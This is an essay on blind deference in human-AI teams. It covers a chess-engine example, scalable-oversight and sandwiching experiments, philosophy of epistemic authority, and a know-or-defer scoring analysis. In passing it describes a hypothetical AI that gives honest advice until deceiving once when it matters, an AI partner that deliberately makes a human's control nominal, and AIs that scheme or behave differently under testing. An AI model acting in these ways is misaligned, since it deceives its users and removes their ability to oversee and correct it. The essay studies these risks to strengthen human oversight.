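# Blind Deference in Human-AI Teams and How to Test for It

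## What blind deference is and how a good score can hide it

In a human-AI team, blind deference means that the person adopts the AI's answer without any assessment that could have led them to reject it. For example, a novice who knows little more than how the pieces move plays chess against a master. The novice is allowed to use a chess engine, a program that searches for the best move, and plays every move it suggests. The master loses because current engines are far stronger than any human player.

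The win is good evidence that the engine is stronger than the master. It is also evidence that the novice can copy moves accurately. The game would have gone the same way with another novice or a mechanical arm moving the pieces, so the result doesn't show how well the novice plays chess. It also doesn't show how this team would do with a faulty engine. If someone had altered the program to give away the queen on move thirty, the novice would have played that move.

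Something close to this happened in June 2021, at an online charity event where Viswanathan Anand, five times world champion, played several celebrities at once (ChessBase India, *Billionaire Nikhil Kamath admits to beating Vishy Anand using unfair means*). One of them was Nikhil Kamath, co-founder of the brokerage firm Zerodha, who had no international rating. Kamath gave away a pawn on his first move and then won. Anand said afterwards that from some point on he could not find a single mistake in Kamath's play. The next day, Kamath admitted that he had used "computers" and had help from "people analysing the game" (RTÉ, 2021).

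The case is not a pure one, because Kamath also had human helpers and had reportedly played at national level until he was seventeen. But it does show that evidence about the person has to come from outside the moves. Anand, one of the best judges of chess moves, found nothing wrong with Kamath's. ChessBase India's writer looked into the matter because he was surprised that this particular player had made them, and he first looked up how strong a player Kamath was.

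### Why "degenerate"

Copying the engine is a degenerate solution to the task of playing as a team. It scores well but lacks the property the task's designer wanted to bring out. The term comes from mathematics, where a degenerate case is a limiting member of a class that differs in kind from the other members and is usually simpler. For example, a triangle whose three corners lie on a straight line has no area. People who work on optimisation use the word more loosely, for a solution that meets the stated objective but defeats its purpose. If one message in a hundred is spam, a spam filter that lets everything through is 99% accurate but catches no spam.

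A human-AI team's answer can be written as *T* = *f*(*H*, *M*), where *H* is the person's own judgement and *M* is the machine's answer. There are many possible functions *f*, because a person can combine the two in many ways. Copying the machine is one of them, *f*(*H*, *M*) = *M*, but its result does not depend on *H*.

When the machine is much the better of the two, rewarding the team's score pushes people towards this function. A small calculation shows how hard. Suppose that the person and the machine each estimate some quantity, say how many days a patient will stay in hospital, and that their errors average out to zero and are independent of each other. The team answers with a weighted average, *wM* + (1 − *w*)*H*. The weight that makes the mean squared error smallest is

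*w* = σ_H² / (σ_H² + σ_M²),

where σ_H and σ_M are the standard deviations of the person's and the machine's errors. If the person's errors are ten times as large as the machine's, the best weight on the machine is 100/101, or about 0.99. A team that weighs the two estimates perfectly then has a mean squared error about one per cent lower than a team that copies. An experimenter with a few hundred answers would have trouble seeing a difference of that size. So in this (admittedly very simple) model the score hardly separates the best possible collaborator from someone who contributes nothing.

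### Four ways of agreeing with a machine

Suppose the engine suggests taking a pawn with the rook, and four different players all do so.

The copier takes the pawn because the move is on the screen. A second player defers to the engine's track record, since she has watched it for years and it has almost never been wrong. A third agrees after looking for replies that would trap or win the rook and finding none. A fourth agrees by independent reasoning, having chosen the move before looking at the screen.

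The scoresheet has the same entry for all of them. They differ in what they would have done if things had been otherwise.

| How the player comes to agree | If this one move were bad | If the engine were known to be poor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Copying | Plays it | Plays it |
| Deferring on a track record | Plays it | Ignores the engine |
| Agreeing after a check | Rejects it, if the check reaches the fault | Checks as before, perhaps harder |
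| Independent reasoning | Probably finds a different move, and has to choose between them | Keeps his own move |

By the strict definition, only the copier defers blindly. The player who goes by the track record assessed the engine, and a bad record would have deterred her. But she didn't assess the move itself, so she would miss a single bad move from a good engine, just as the copier would. The two are therefore equivalent for anyone who needs to know whether a person would catch a particular error.

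A player has checked an engine's move only if the check could have led her to reject it. If she finds the engine's explanation convincing, but an equally fluent explanation of a losing move would have convinced her too, she has in effect copied the move. Her reasoning is more clearly independent if it comes before she sees the engine's move, because afterwards she may only be finding reasons for it. If she does reach the same move first, her agreement is additional evidence for it, because the two judgements were formed separately.

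Checking an answer takes less skill than working it out independently. Many chess players who would never have found a strong move can see, once shown it, that it doesn't lose a rook. Any hope of people supervising machines more capable than themselves depends heavily on this difference, which may not be equally large in every field.

Real people also switch between these. A person may check the first ten answers carefully, come to trust the machine, and copy the next fifty.

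### Overreliance, automation bias and complementarity

Researchers had terms for parts of this before language models. Overreliance means following a machine when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) connect the two to "misuse" and "disuse" of automation in Parasuraman and Riley's 1997 typology. They also stress that overreliance is a behavior rather than a feeling. Trust influences it, but so do other factors, such as wanting to save time. A programmer who distrusts a coding assistant still overrelies on it if they paste in its insecure code because it is late in the day.

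Automation bias is the tendency to assume that a machine's answer is correct and to neglect evidence against it. Ibrahim and colleagues list it among the mental mechanisms researchers have proposed to explain overreliance, along with complacency and offloading mental work onto a tool.

Blind deference differs from overreliance, which can occur only when the machine gives a wrong answer. Someone who copies forty answers from a machine that happens to be right every time has deferred blindly forty times without overrelying. A study that measures only overreliance will not detect this person's blind deference until the machine makes a mistake.

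Complementarity means that a team does better than both the human alone and the machine alone. Pure copying can't produce it, because copied answers get the same score as the machine's. But a team that does no better than the machine isn't necessarily copying, since the person may have worked hard and added errors of their own. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes one way this can happen. A doctor receives an AI recommendation that already takes the key test results into account, doesn't realise it, and adjusts for those results again. The doctor's scrutiny makes the advice worse because it counts the same evidence twice. In the terms of the hospital-stay example, the errors of person and machine are not independent, but the person treats them as if they were.

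### Supervising systems that know more than their supervisors

Blind deference particularly concerns alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems do what people intend. They expect that people will have to supervise systems that know more than they do, and a person who approves every output isn't supervising. Methods meant to let people supervise AI systems more capable than themselves are called scalable oversight. Research on these methods has begun to draw on the study of human-AI teams. For example, *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on scalable oversight, reviews the work on complementarity as part of its background.

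A few years ago, researchers who wanted to study this problem had no AI system that exceeded human ability across the board. *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (Cotra, 2021) proposed working with "narrowly superhuman" models, meaning those better than some sizeable group of people at a particular task. Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, started from the language model GPT-3. It had been trained on so much text about illness that it could plausibly have given better health advice than strangers on Reddit. By default it didn't, because it continued prompts as a random internet user might. Cotra asked how people with less medical knowledge than the model could get its best advice, and how they could tell whether they had. She credited people at OpenAI and DeepMind with similar ideas.

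She wanted "fuzzy" tasks, which have no simple automatic signal of success. That ruled out the board game Go, where wins and losses are enough to train a program to superhuman strength without a human judge. The same goes for chess. The novice with the engine finds out at the end whether the game was lost, but a person who follows a model's health advice may never find out whether better advice was available.

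Cotra proposed, as a next step, to "sandwich" a model between two groups of people, one less capable than the model at a task and one more capable, and then find a way for the less capable group to reproduce the more capable group's judgements. In her examples, experts would first train a reference model. Software engineers, for instance, would train a model to write short functions, and people who couldn't code would then try to match its performance using their own process. She suggested the same for long answers to questions in economics or physics, with non-experts who knew very little about the subject. For translation, the non-experts would be fluent in one of the two languages and have perhaps only a dictionary for the other. The less capable group might get help from models that explain technical terms or find and summarise papers, or they might split the problem among many people.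 She wanted to do this with existing models so that researchers could practise what they will eventually need to be good at while mistakes are still survivable.

One commenter on the post argued that a project that measures its success entirely by human feedback is doomed, because its outputs will look good to the people judging them without being good. He thought sandwiching did address this problem, but gave 80% odds that nobody would solve it in a general way without major conceptual progress. He compared it to a business owner and a lawyer drafting a contract. The owner knows what he wants but not the law, and the contract is usually worse than one written by an owner with legal training. He also worried that readers would miss the condition that makes the problem interesting, which is that the experts must be "completely and totally absent from the training process" and that none of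 their data can be used in it. Cotra agreed with the condition and wrote that she should have stressed it more. She was less pessimistic about the difficulty because few people had yet tried.

The condition matters for deference because if experts had helped to train the model under test, its answers would already contain their judgement, and non-experts could reach expert level by approving everything. Another commenter suggested a simpler test for those who could not run the full design, which is to check whether people supervise better with the tool than without it. That is a sensible first check, but the chess novice passes it easily.

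Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, turned the proposal into an experimental design and ran a small first trial of it. In their version, the non-experts work with the model until they are convinced that it performs well, without any help from the experts, including anything the experts have already written. The experts then judge how far the non-experts succeeded. If they failed, the researchers revise the method and start another round. The long-run aim is a method that works on the first attempt without experts to correct it, because no experts will know more than some future systems.

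Bowman and colleagues ask non-experts to perform the task reliably and to build justified confidence that they are doing so. A non-expert who copies the model's answers may perform reliably if the model is good enough, but has no grounds for that confidence, and experts who grade only the finished answers will not notice. The design offers some protection because it requires a model whose answers, taken at face value, are clearly worse than the experts' own, so copying alone should fall short. That protection shrinks as the model's unaided answers approach the experts' level. Copying also leaves a team open to a model that misleads on purpose. The games in *Deception Chess* imitate this danger by giving a player one honest adviser and two deceptive ones.

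## When deference is a failure and when it is reasonable

Before testing whether a person and a machine cooperate, an experimenter has to decide what would count as cooperation. The philosopher Michael Bratman answers this question for pairs of people in *Shared Cooperative Activity* (1992, reprinted 1999). He starts from ordinary cases, such as singing a duet or painting a house, and notes that two people can paint the same house without cooperating if neither knows about the other's work, or if both know and don't care.

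### What cooperation asks of each partner

Bratman gives three conditions that cooperation has to meet. In *Designing Human-Agent Collaborations*, Cila (2022) applies them to robots and software and explains them with the example of two flatmates, John and Bob, cleaning their living room.

- **Commitment to the joint activity.** Both intend that they clean the room together, though their reasons can differ. John may want a clean home while Bob hopes to find a lost earphone.
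- **Mutual responsiveness.** Each adjusts to what the other intends and does, knowing that the other is trying to do the same. Bob fills the mop bucket when he sees that John has nearly finished vacuuming.
- **Commitment to mutual support.** Each is ready to help the other with his part. Bob will lift the sofa so that John can vacuum under it. John may refuse to help with the windows if it would take him an extra hour, but he has to weigh it.

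Suppose John and Bob agree that John will vacuum before work and Bob will mop in the evening. They have coordinated their plans, but after that, neither responds to what the other does. Bratman calls this "prepackaged cooperation" and doesn't count it as a shared cooperative activity, which also requires partners to respond to each other while they work.

The chess novice who copies an engine probably meets the commitment condition, since he wants to win and does everything the engine suggests to that end. He fails on mutual responsiveness. He follows the engine's moves but has no plan of his own to adjust, and he gives the engine nothing to respond to because all his moves come from it. He also fails on mutual support because he can't help with trouble he doesn't notice, and would go on copying the engine even if it restarted on a much weaker setting.

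The novice doesn't achieve even prepackaged cooperation, because John and Bob each do some of the cleaning, whereas he only copies the engine's moves onto the board. Another player has studied the engine's record and found that it handles openings better than she does and blocked positions worse, so she lets it choose her moves only in the opening. She doesn't check those moves either, but she has used her judgement in deciding when to follow the engine.

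An engine presumably has no intentions, so it can't fully meet Bratman's conditions. Cila doesn't require machines to copy every feature of human collaboration, and an experimenter can test only whether the human meets their share of the conditions.

Shapiro's *Massively Shared Agency* (2011) explains why Bratman also requires each partner to intend that the activity come about through the other's intentions. If one cook took hold of another's hands and chopped the vegetables with them, both would in a sense have made dinner, but only one would have acted. The novice is in much the same position as the cook whose hands were used, except that he lent his willingly. Bratman also requires the partners' detailed plans to fit together. In another of Shapiro's cases, one cook wants to deglaze the pan with water, and the other secretly fills the measuring cup with wine. The first cook pours it in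 and so helps carry out a plan she never accepted. A person who copies a machine is open to this kind of substitution at every step, since they have no plan of their own to compare its advice with.

These conditions may be too demanding for some teams. Bratman deliberately left out activities with an authority structure, such as an orchestra following its conductor. Shapiro considers this a serious limitation, because most large undertakings depend on people who follow instructions and may not care much about the goal. *Cooperation*, a philosophy paper, goes further and argues that researchers should study cooperation partly separately from shared intentions.

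*Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2025) argues that what counts as cooperative depends on the relationship. A chatbot that refuses to discuss a user's loneliness has failed if its job is to screen people for mental health problems, but the same refusal is reasonable from a maths tutor. The human's role matters too. A patient who follows a doctor's instructions is normally doing what a patient should, but an inspector who signs whatever the builder hands him isn't doing his job. So the experimenter should write down the person's role before choosing a measure of success.

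### Four arguments against copying, and when each holds

If a person copies a machine's answers and no one else checks them, every wrong answer goes through. This is a reason not to defer only if the person could catch some errors and catching them is worth the false alarms. Suppose a machine gives 1,000 answers, 10 of them wrong, and a checker stops half of the wrong answers but also rejects 1% of the right ones. She prevents 5 errors and throws out about 10 good answers. Her checking is worthwhile if letting an error through does more than twice as much harm as throwing out a good answer. That is easily true for drug doses but probably not for film recommendations. If she can't recognise any of the errors, her checking only throws out good answers, and the safeguard has to come from elsewhere, such as a second expert or a test of the finished product.

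**Blind deference leaves out what only the human knows.** The person may know facts that the machine lacks, though this advantage shrinks as models improve. The person's knowledge of what they want is a more lasting advantage. Alignment researchers study this with assistance games, in which a human and a machine work towards the same objective but only the human knows what it is. Both receive the same payoff, *u*(*a*, θ), where *a* is what they do and θ is what the human wants. The machine starts with probabilities for the possible values of θ and revises them as it observes the human's behaviour.

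Take a machine that recommends one of two treatments. Sixty patients in a hundred would accept severe side effects in order to live longer, and forty would rather have a shorter life with fewer side effects. Knowing only these proportions, the machine recommends the life-extending treatment to everyone. When a patient accepts, it revises its estimate by Bayes' rule:

P(θ | accepts) = P(accepts | θ) × P(θ) / P(accepts).

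A patient who copies the machine's recommendation accepts it regardless of what they want, so P(accepts | θ) is 1 for every θ. P(accepts) is then also 1, and the acceptance doesn't change the machine's probabilities. Forty patients get a treatment they wouldn't have chosen, although one sentence from each of them would have been enough to change the recommendation.

This argument has little force in chess, where everyone knows that the aim is to win. It is also weaker if the patient first says what matters to them and then follows the machine's advice about how to get it. But advice doesn't always separate goals from the means of reaching them. In *What Do Experts Know?*, Fileva warns that what experts present as expert opinion often includes values from outside their field. "You should have the operation" may combine a medical prediction with a view about how much pain an extra year is worth.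 A patient can reasonably defer on the prediction and still object to the view about pain.

**Good results from copying an honest machine don't show that copying a deceptive one is safe.** Someone who copies every answer will copy the deceptive ones too. A hundred good results may not even show that the machine is honest, because a machine that meant to mislead its user once, when it mattered most, would have good reason to give the same sound advice as an honest machine until then.

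How much users should worry about an AI being dishonest depends on how likely dishonesty is and whether they have evidence about it besides the AI's past answers. They have little reason to worry about a popular chess engine whose code is public. There is more reason to worry when supervising a new AI system that might have learned to behave well under observation, and a long record of good answers won't remove that worry.

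**A human's control can become nominal even while the team wins.** In the Queen's Dilemma, a chess thought experiment, an AI plays White against a human and a second AI, who play Black together. The human may move only the queen, and only after rolling a six on a die, though they can also pass. Their AI partner can move any piece, including the queen. The die represents how much faster AI systems can act than people. The human wants to win and tells the partner to put winning above everything else.

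If the human is a weak player, each of their moves is a risk, so the partner might arrange its pieces to leave the queen few squares to move to and limit the damage it can do. The human can still make any legal queen move when the die allows it, but those moves hardly affect the game any more. A queen can get boxed in through bad luck during normal play, but here the partner has done it on purpose because the human moves the queen.

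An obvious reply is that the human gave a bad instruction. If they wanted to take part in the game as well as win it, a partner that pursued their real aims would have accepted a lower chance of winning so that they could take part. If they cared only about winning, they have lost nothing. This seems right, but it doesn't cover cases where human control is a safeguard against a partner with the wrong aims. In those cases, the human's interventions must be effective, whether or not they enjoy making them.

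The human in this example may examine every move carefully, so the problem isn't blind deference. The novice with the engine, by contrast, can play any legal move but never uses that freedom. Either team can win without the person's judgement affecting the game. An experimenter therefore has to look at both how much the person could have changed and how carefully they checked.

### The case for letting a better judge decide

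There is a serious argument that people are worse at getting things right if they always give some weight to their own judgement, even though doing so may seem responsible.

In the estimates of hospital stays, the best weight on the person's own estimate was about 1%. If they give it more than about 2%, the team does worse than it would by copying the machine. At 10%, the team's mean squared error is 81% higher than the machine's alone. People rarely know their own reliability well enough to keep the weight within so small a range, so copying is safer, even though it isn't quite the best policy.

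The legal philosopher Joseph Raz made a more general version of this argument in the 1980s, about authority over what people do. Suppose someone knows that an authority is right more often than she is in some range of cases, but she still forms her own view each time and then gives the authority's view some extra weight. She does as well as the authority when this leads her to agree with it, but keeps her own, higher rate of error when she still disagrees. Unless she has further information, she does best by letting the authority's judgement replace hers completely.

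Suppose a machine answers 950 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions correctly, a person answers 700 correctly, and their errors are independent. They disagree on 320 questions, and the machine is right on 285 of those. If the person overrules the machine on a random tenth of their disagreements, the team's expected score drops from 950 to 925. Her confidence in her own answers doesn't help her decide when to overrule the machine unless it is higher when she is right.

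Linda Zagzebski extended the idea from action to belief. According to her Preemption Thesis, when someone learns that an epistemic authority (roughly, a person with better judgement than theirs on the subject) believes something, the rational response is to adopt that belief. The fact that the authority holds it should replace all their earlier reasons on the question, rather than be weighed alongside them. McMyler points out in *Epistemic Authority, Preemption, and Normative Power* that her first cases don't involve anyone giving advice. They concern a person who trusts how someone else arrives at a belief more than how they would arrive at it themselves. A weaker chess player who sees what move a grandmaster has chosen is in this position, even if the grandmaster has never spoken to her.

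Christoph Jäger, in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2016), objects that the preemption thesis gives bad results when a person already agrees with the authority, perhaps for the same reasons. For example, a student might prove a theorem and then hear that her teacher believes it too. Under the thesis, she should replace her proof with the fact that her teacher agrees, which seems to leave her worse off.

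Jäger finds a similar problem when a person and an authority lean the same way with different degrees of confidence. Suppose a claim starts at even odds, a person's evidence alone would make her 80% confident, and an authority with separate evidence is 90% confident. Expressed as odds, these are 4 to 1 and 9 to 1, which multiply to 36 to 1, or about 97%. Preemption leaves her at the authority's 90%. However, multiplying the odds is valid only if the evidence is separate. Otherwise she counts the shared evidence twice, like the doctor who adjusted an AI recommendation for test results it already reflected.

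Whether a person should defer depends mainly on whether she has information that the machine's answer doesn't already reflect. Raz's argument assumes that she doesn't. In the example of the 1,000 questions, suppose she overrules the machine only when she can point to a definite fault in its answer. She finds a real fault in 20 of the 35 cases where she is right and the machine is wrong, and imagines one in 5 of the 285 where the machine is right. The team then scores 965, which is 15 more than the machine alone. The machine's average reliability is a good reason to defer to it in general, but she can still reject a particular answer that has a visible fault.

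### Outrageous advice and predatory experts

Not all defenders of preemption accept that last step. In *Preemptive Authority*, Thomas Grundmann considers an expert who announces that it will rain millstones tomorrow. He notes that most philosophers share the intuition that the rational response is to doubt the expert. But if the expert's view replaces the listener's own reasons, it is hard to see what reasons the listener has left for calling the forecast absurd.

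Ordinary experience supports the intuition about millstones, but it can mislead in fields where the listener knows little. A queen sacrifice suggested by a strong chess engine looks like a blunder to a novice but usually isn't one. If he vetoed every move that shocked him, he would reject some of the best advice he gets. He needs to know how often the moves that shock him turn out to be bad, which an experimenter can measure.

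In *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert* (2021), Jennifer Lackey objects to the rule that an expert's word should replace all of one's own reasons. Some experts use their authority to harm the people who trust them, such as doctors who touch patients improperly and call it treatment. A patient may sense that something is wrong, but the rule requires her to set aside her own reasons about what proper treatment involves, including the evidence that could protect her. The more faithfully she follows the rule, the easier she is to abuse. Lackey proposes treating experts as advisers, whose opinions are evidence to weigh along with everything else.

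Hexsel replies with a more limited version of the Preemption Thesis, which says people may rationally disagree with authorities only in a restricted range of cases. He argues that accepting this version doesn't condemn anyone to being harmed by predatory authorities. One way to guard against such authorities while still deferring is to separate evidence about the subject from evidence about the expert. A patient could defer to a doctor on what a symptom means and still treat it as a warning if the doctor insists that nobody else be in the room.

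That separation is harder to use with a machine. A patient can watch how a doctor behaves, ask a nurse, or look up complaints. A person working with an AI system often has only its answers, so evidence about its honesty has to come largely from checking them. Someone who stops checking them also loses most of their evidence about the adviser. This makes Lackey's objection stronger for machines than for doctors, at least where no outside body has tested the machine thoroughly.

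Deferring to a perfectly honest adviser can also fail if the person doesn't understand the advice well enough to follow it up. *The Divine Move Paradox & Thinking as a Species*, a forum post, describes a form of chess in which a player may ask an AI for the best move once per game. She asks at the critical moment and gets a move that makes no sense to her. She plays it, can't understand the position that follows, and loses. The move was best for someone who could follow it up. She might have done better with a weaker move that she understood, or with the AI's help to the end of the game.

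Similarly, game-playing programs that learn by playing with copies of themselves can do badly when they cooperate with people, because people don't act as the copies did. An AI's good record at giving the best answer is therefore a reason to follow its answer only if the person can carry out the steps that come next.

### Planning to defer

Some alignment researchers expect people to hand over large decisions to AI systems and want to prepare for it. *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that as AI systems improve, people who insist on making every decision themselves will find this increasingly impractical and will fall behind those who don't. It also predicts that control, meaning safeguards that would hold even if the AI were working against its users, will become infeasible at some level of capability.

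In this essay, deferring means letting AI systems do almost all of the work of building and aligning their successors, managing outside dangers and making strategic decisions. The degree of deference can vary. Under full deference, people trust the AI with everything and would be in trouble if it turned out to be seriously misaligned. Under partial deference, they might keep some weak safeguards or hand over only some tasks. For instance, if the AI systems were trustworthy in everything except strategy, people could keep making the strategic choices until later systems improved.

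He writes that deferring in a hurry "poses huge risks" and that buying more time for safety work would be much better. If people do have to defer, he recommends choosing systems only slightly more capable than the job requires, because more capable ones are harder to oversee and more likely to scheme, or secretly pursue their own aims. He hopes that the first systems would be good enough to make their successors more trustworthy, and that each generation would do the same for the next. He is fairly confident that something like this can happen but says it is unclear how easy it would be to achieve. Given a good start and perhaps a month's lead over outside dangers, he tentatively puts the chance that the systems would manage the risks at over 90%.

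The plan answers some of the arguments against copying. People would still make the long-run decisions about values, so their wishes would count. They would also test the systems beforehand, which makes this closer to deferring on a track record than to copying. But the essay mostly assumes that someone has already dealt with scheming and other problems that could make tests of behaviour misleading, such as poisoned training data or an AI that acts differently because it knows it is being tested. A good track record is least informative when these problems are present. The essay is a good guide to what else has to go right if the AI systems are honest, but the case for relying on them still needs separate evidence that they are.

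### A working criterion

Experimenters can test for blind deference without settling all of this. As a workable test, they can count deference as blind if the person would have followed the advice just as readily had it contained an error they could have detected.

The criterion compares two situations, so a run of correct answers can't show whether someone meets it. "Just as readily" allows for degrees. A person who follows 95% of sound advice and 60% of advice with a visible fault is checking something, though not reliably. The gap between the two rates can measure how well the person tells sound advice from visibly faulty advice.

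Whether a person could have detected an error depends on their knowledge, time and tools. A novice chess player knows that the queen is valuable, so if he follows an AI's suggestion that simply gives it away, he is deferring blindly. If the flaw in the move appears only twenty moves later, he could not have detected it, and a grandmaster might have done the same. Experimenters therefore have to find out which errors participants can recognise, for example by showing similar people the faulty answers and asking them to look for mistakes.

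Whether deference is blind also depends on the kind of error. The player who defers because of an engine's track record can detect a bad engine but not an isolated error, so researchers should specify which of the two their study tests. For isolated errors, this criterion is broader than the strict definition of blind deference because it includes people who assessed the machine carefully and then stopped checking its answers.

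Blind deference in this sense isn't always a mistake. A commuter who follows a navigation app without looking at the map loses only ten minutes if the app is wrong. Whether blindness matters in a given task depends on the arguments about consequences, wishes, dishonesty and control.

A harder case is the player who sees that the engine's move gives away her queen but plays it anyway, because she assumes the engine has found something she missed. With a strong engine, she may well be right to play it. But if no fault she found would ever stop her, noticing faults has no effect on what she does, and by this criterion she defers as blindly as the novice. To find out whether anything would stop her, an experimenter has to see what she does when the engine's move loses the queen for nothing.

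## Calculating what deference alone would score

A team can score well even if nobody checks the machine's answers, so a researcher should calculate the score that deference alone would produce before crediting the team with scrutiny. A person who copies every answer will match the machine's accuracy, but a person can beat that score without examining any of the machine's answers.

### The know-or-defer score

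Suppose she answers for herself when she knows the answer and copies the machine when she doesn't. This is the know-or-defer strategy. She knows a share *k* of the answers, and the machine is right with probability *m*, whether or not the question is one she knows. She gets every question she knows right and a share *m* of the others, so the team scores

*k* + (1 − *k*)*m* = *m* + *k*(1 − *m*).

The right-hand side shows that she beats the machine by *k*(1 − *m*), the share of questions she knows and the machine gets wrong. She also does better than she would alone, as long as the machine is better than guessing. The team therefore achieves complementarity even though she never scrutinizes the machine's answers.

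Suppose a person answers 100 questions with two choices each. She knows 30 of the answers and guesses on the other 70, getting about 35 of those right, so she scores 65% alone. The machine alone scores 75%. Under know-or-defer, she answers the 30 she knows and accepts the machine's answer on the other 70. The machine gets three quarters of those right, so the team scores 82.5%. A researcher who saw only these three percentages might well conclude that the person and the machine had reasoned together.

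The gain shrinks quickly as the machine improves or the questions get harder for the person.

| Person knows | Person alone | Machine alone | Know-or-defer | Gain over machine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 65% | 75% | 82.5% | 7.5 points |
| 30% | 65% | 95% | 96.5% | 1.5 points |
| 5% | 52.5% | 95% | 95.25% | 0.25 points |

A gain of 0.25 percentage points is one extra right answer in 400 questions. Scalable oversight is meant for cases like the bottom row, where the machine is right far more often than the person. A team's success with know-or-defer on easier questions is no reason to expect it to succeed there.

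The strategy has some value, because she would reject a wrong answer to any question she knows. By the working criterion for blind deference, she isn't deferring blindly on those questions. But she adds only what she knew before the machine answered, and on the other questions she would accept a wrong answer as readily as a right one.

Researchers can't observe *k* directly, but they can estimate it from how well people do alone. If there are *c* choices and a person guesses evenly whenever she doesn't know, her accuracy alone is *h* = *k* + (1 − *k*)/*c*. Solving for *k* gives

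*k* = (*h* − 1/*c*) / (1 − 1/*c*),

which is 2*h* − 1 for two choices.

The formula assumes that people either know an answer or have no idea, but real people also have hunches. Someone could also score 65% alone by having a hunch about every question, each with a 65% chance of being right. The formula would give her a *k* of 0.30 and predict a team score of 82.5%. But she should never overrule a machine that is right 75% of the time, so the best she can do without examining its answers is 75%. When people's knowledge consists mostly of hunches, the estimate is closer to an upper limit than a prediction.

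### When the person and the machine know the same things

The formula also assumes that the machine is equally accurate on the questions the person knows and the ones they don't. Often it will be more accurate on the questions the person knows, because facts that many people know probably appear in many of its training texts.

The team's answers differ from the machine's only on questions that the person answers herself. The team's gain over the machine is therefore *k*(1 − *m*ₖ), where *m*ₖ is the machine's accuracy on those questions. In the first example, the machine gets 25 of 100 questions wrong and the person knows 30. The team scores 75% if the machine is right on all 30, because she adds nothing, and 100% if all 25 of its errors fall among them. The 82.5% figure assumes that the machine's errors are unrelated to which questions she knows.

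People are also sometimes wrong when they are sure. If a person answers a share *a* of the questions herself, gets a proportion *r* of them right, and defers to the machine on the rest, she changes the team's score by *a*(*r* − *m*ₐ) compared with the machine alone, where *m*ₐ is the machine's accuracy on the questions she answers. For example, if she answers 30% of the questions and gets 90% of those right, she adds 4.5 percentage points when the machine is right on 75% of those questions, but subtracts 1.5 points when it is right on 95% of them.

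Data from Google DeepMind fit this version of the formula closely. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people and an AI system to judge whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models were factually accurate. The AI was right on 87.7% of them, and the majority vote of several people was right on 80.6%. The researchers ran the AI 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence by the share of runs that agreed. They then replaced its verdict with the people's vote on the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest.

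On those 280 sentences, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the people 71.3%. Multiplying the 10.8-point difference by 280/1,918 gives a gain of 1.6 points, which raises accuracy from 87.7% to the 89.3% that Jain and colleagues reported. The people also found these sentences harder than the rest. If they had scored their usual 80.6%, the gain would have been 2.9 points, so the overlap in which sentences were hard for the people and the AI reduced the gain by nearly half.

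This improvement is statistically significant. But the people judged the sentences without seeing the AI's verdicts, and a rule based on confidence determined whose answer to use. So a team can outperform both of its members even if neither has seen the other's work.

### The first sandwiching experiment

The trial by Bowman and colleagues made this calculation matter for alignment research. They simplified the sandwiching design by letting participants only chat with the model, not retrain it, and by replacing the experts with an answer key.

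The questions came from two multiple-choice datasets with four options per question. MMLU consists largely of practice questions for school, university and professional exams. QuALITY's questions are about short stories of around 5,000 words, which take 15 to 30 minutes to read. Participants had five minutes per QuALITY question, so they could search the story but not read it all.

Five people worked on each set. Each answered 100 questions with help from a 52-billion-parameter chat assistant, then 100 different questions without it. The researchers revealed the correct answer after every question, and acknowledged that this would be impossible when people supervise a model on questions nobody can answer. They also left out one person from each group who did far better alone than the other four (84% against 57% on MMLU, and 89% against 49% on QuALITY). Such people don't fit a design that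 requires participants to know less than the model, but excluding them makes it harder to notice when the model's help is useless.

The last row of this table applies the know-or-defer formula to the first two rows. The other rows show the accuracies that Bowman and colleagues reported.

| | MMLU | QuALITY |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
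| Model, with the best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Person with model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with model, weighted vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Know-or-defer, calculated | 75.6% | 72.0% |

In 2022 this was an encouraging result. People working with an unreliable assistant scored much higher than either they or the assistant did alone, and they described sensible ways of questioning it. They asked for individual facts before asking for an answer, turned each option into a separate true-or-false question, and cleared the conversation between questions to check whether the assistant's answers were consistent. The models are long out of date, but the experiment is still the natural starting point for anyone designing a similar one.

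On MMLU, a person who scores 57.2% alone on four-choice questions has an estimated *k* of 0.43. If she copies the model on the rest, she scores 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572, or 75.6%. The participants scored 75.4%. They may have questioned the model carefully, but deference alone could account for their score.

The match is partly luck. Four people gave 400 answers, so the observed figure has a standard error of at least two points. It is also unclear which accuracy to use for the model. A participant who asked it to reason step by step might have got answers closer to the 65.6% accuracy of the best prompting method, and know-or-defer would then give about 80%. So a score of 75.4% is no evidence that the participants scrutinized the model's answers, although the calculation can't establish what they did.

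On QuALITY, the participants scored nearly five points above the calculated figure. Several asked the model for a quotation from the story and then looked for it in the text, which is real scrutiny, because a made-up quotation wouldn't be there. But know-or-defer gives 77.3% when calculated with the better prompting method's accuracy, slightly more than the participants scored. The scores alone therefore don't show whether the participants did more than defer on QuALITY either, though their accounts make scrutiny more plausible there than on MMLU.

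### Did longer conversations help?

Gabriel Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts of these conversations for *Confirmation bias*. On MMLU, people did worse when they questioned the model for longer, whereas one might expect them to do better if cross-examining it had produced the good results. Participants sent an average of 4.52 messages on questions they answered correctly and 5.60 on those they got wrong. Each extra message was associated with about 7% lower odds of a correct answer, and people were most accurate when they sent no messages at all. They were also less accurate on questions where they had reset the conversation at least once, even though participants had recommended resetting as a technique.

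The same pattern was stronger in a repeat of the experiment with a better model, where the averages were 3.61 and 5.80 messages. There was no such pattern on QuALITY, where the averages were 4.53 for correct answers and 4.54 for wrong ones.

Recchia and colleagues suggest that know-or-defer explains at least part of the MMLU result. Someone who knows the answer gives it without consulting the model, and is usually right. They argue that the strategy would have helped little on QuALITY, because nobody could know the answers without reading the story.

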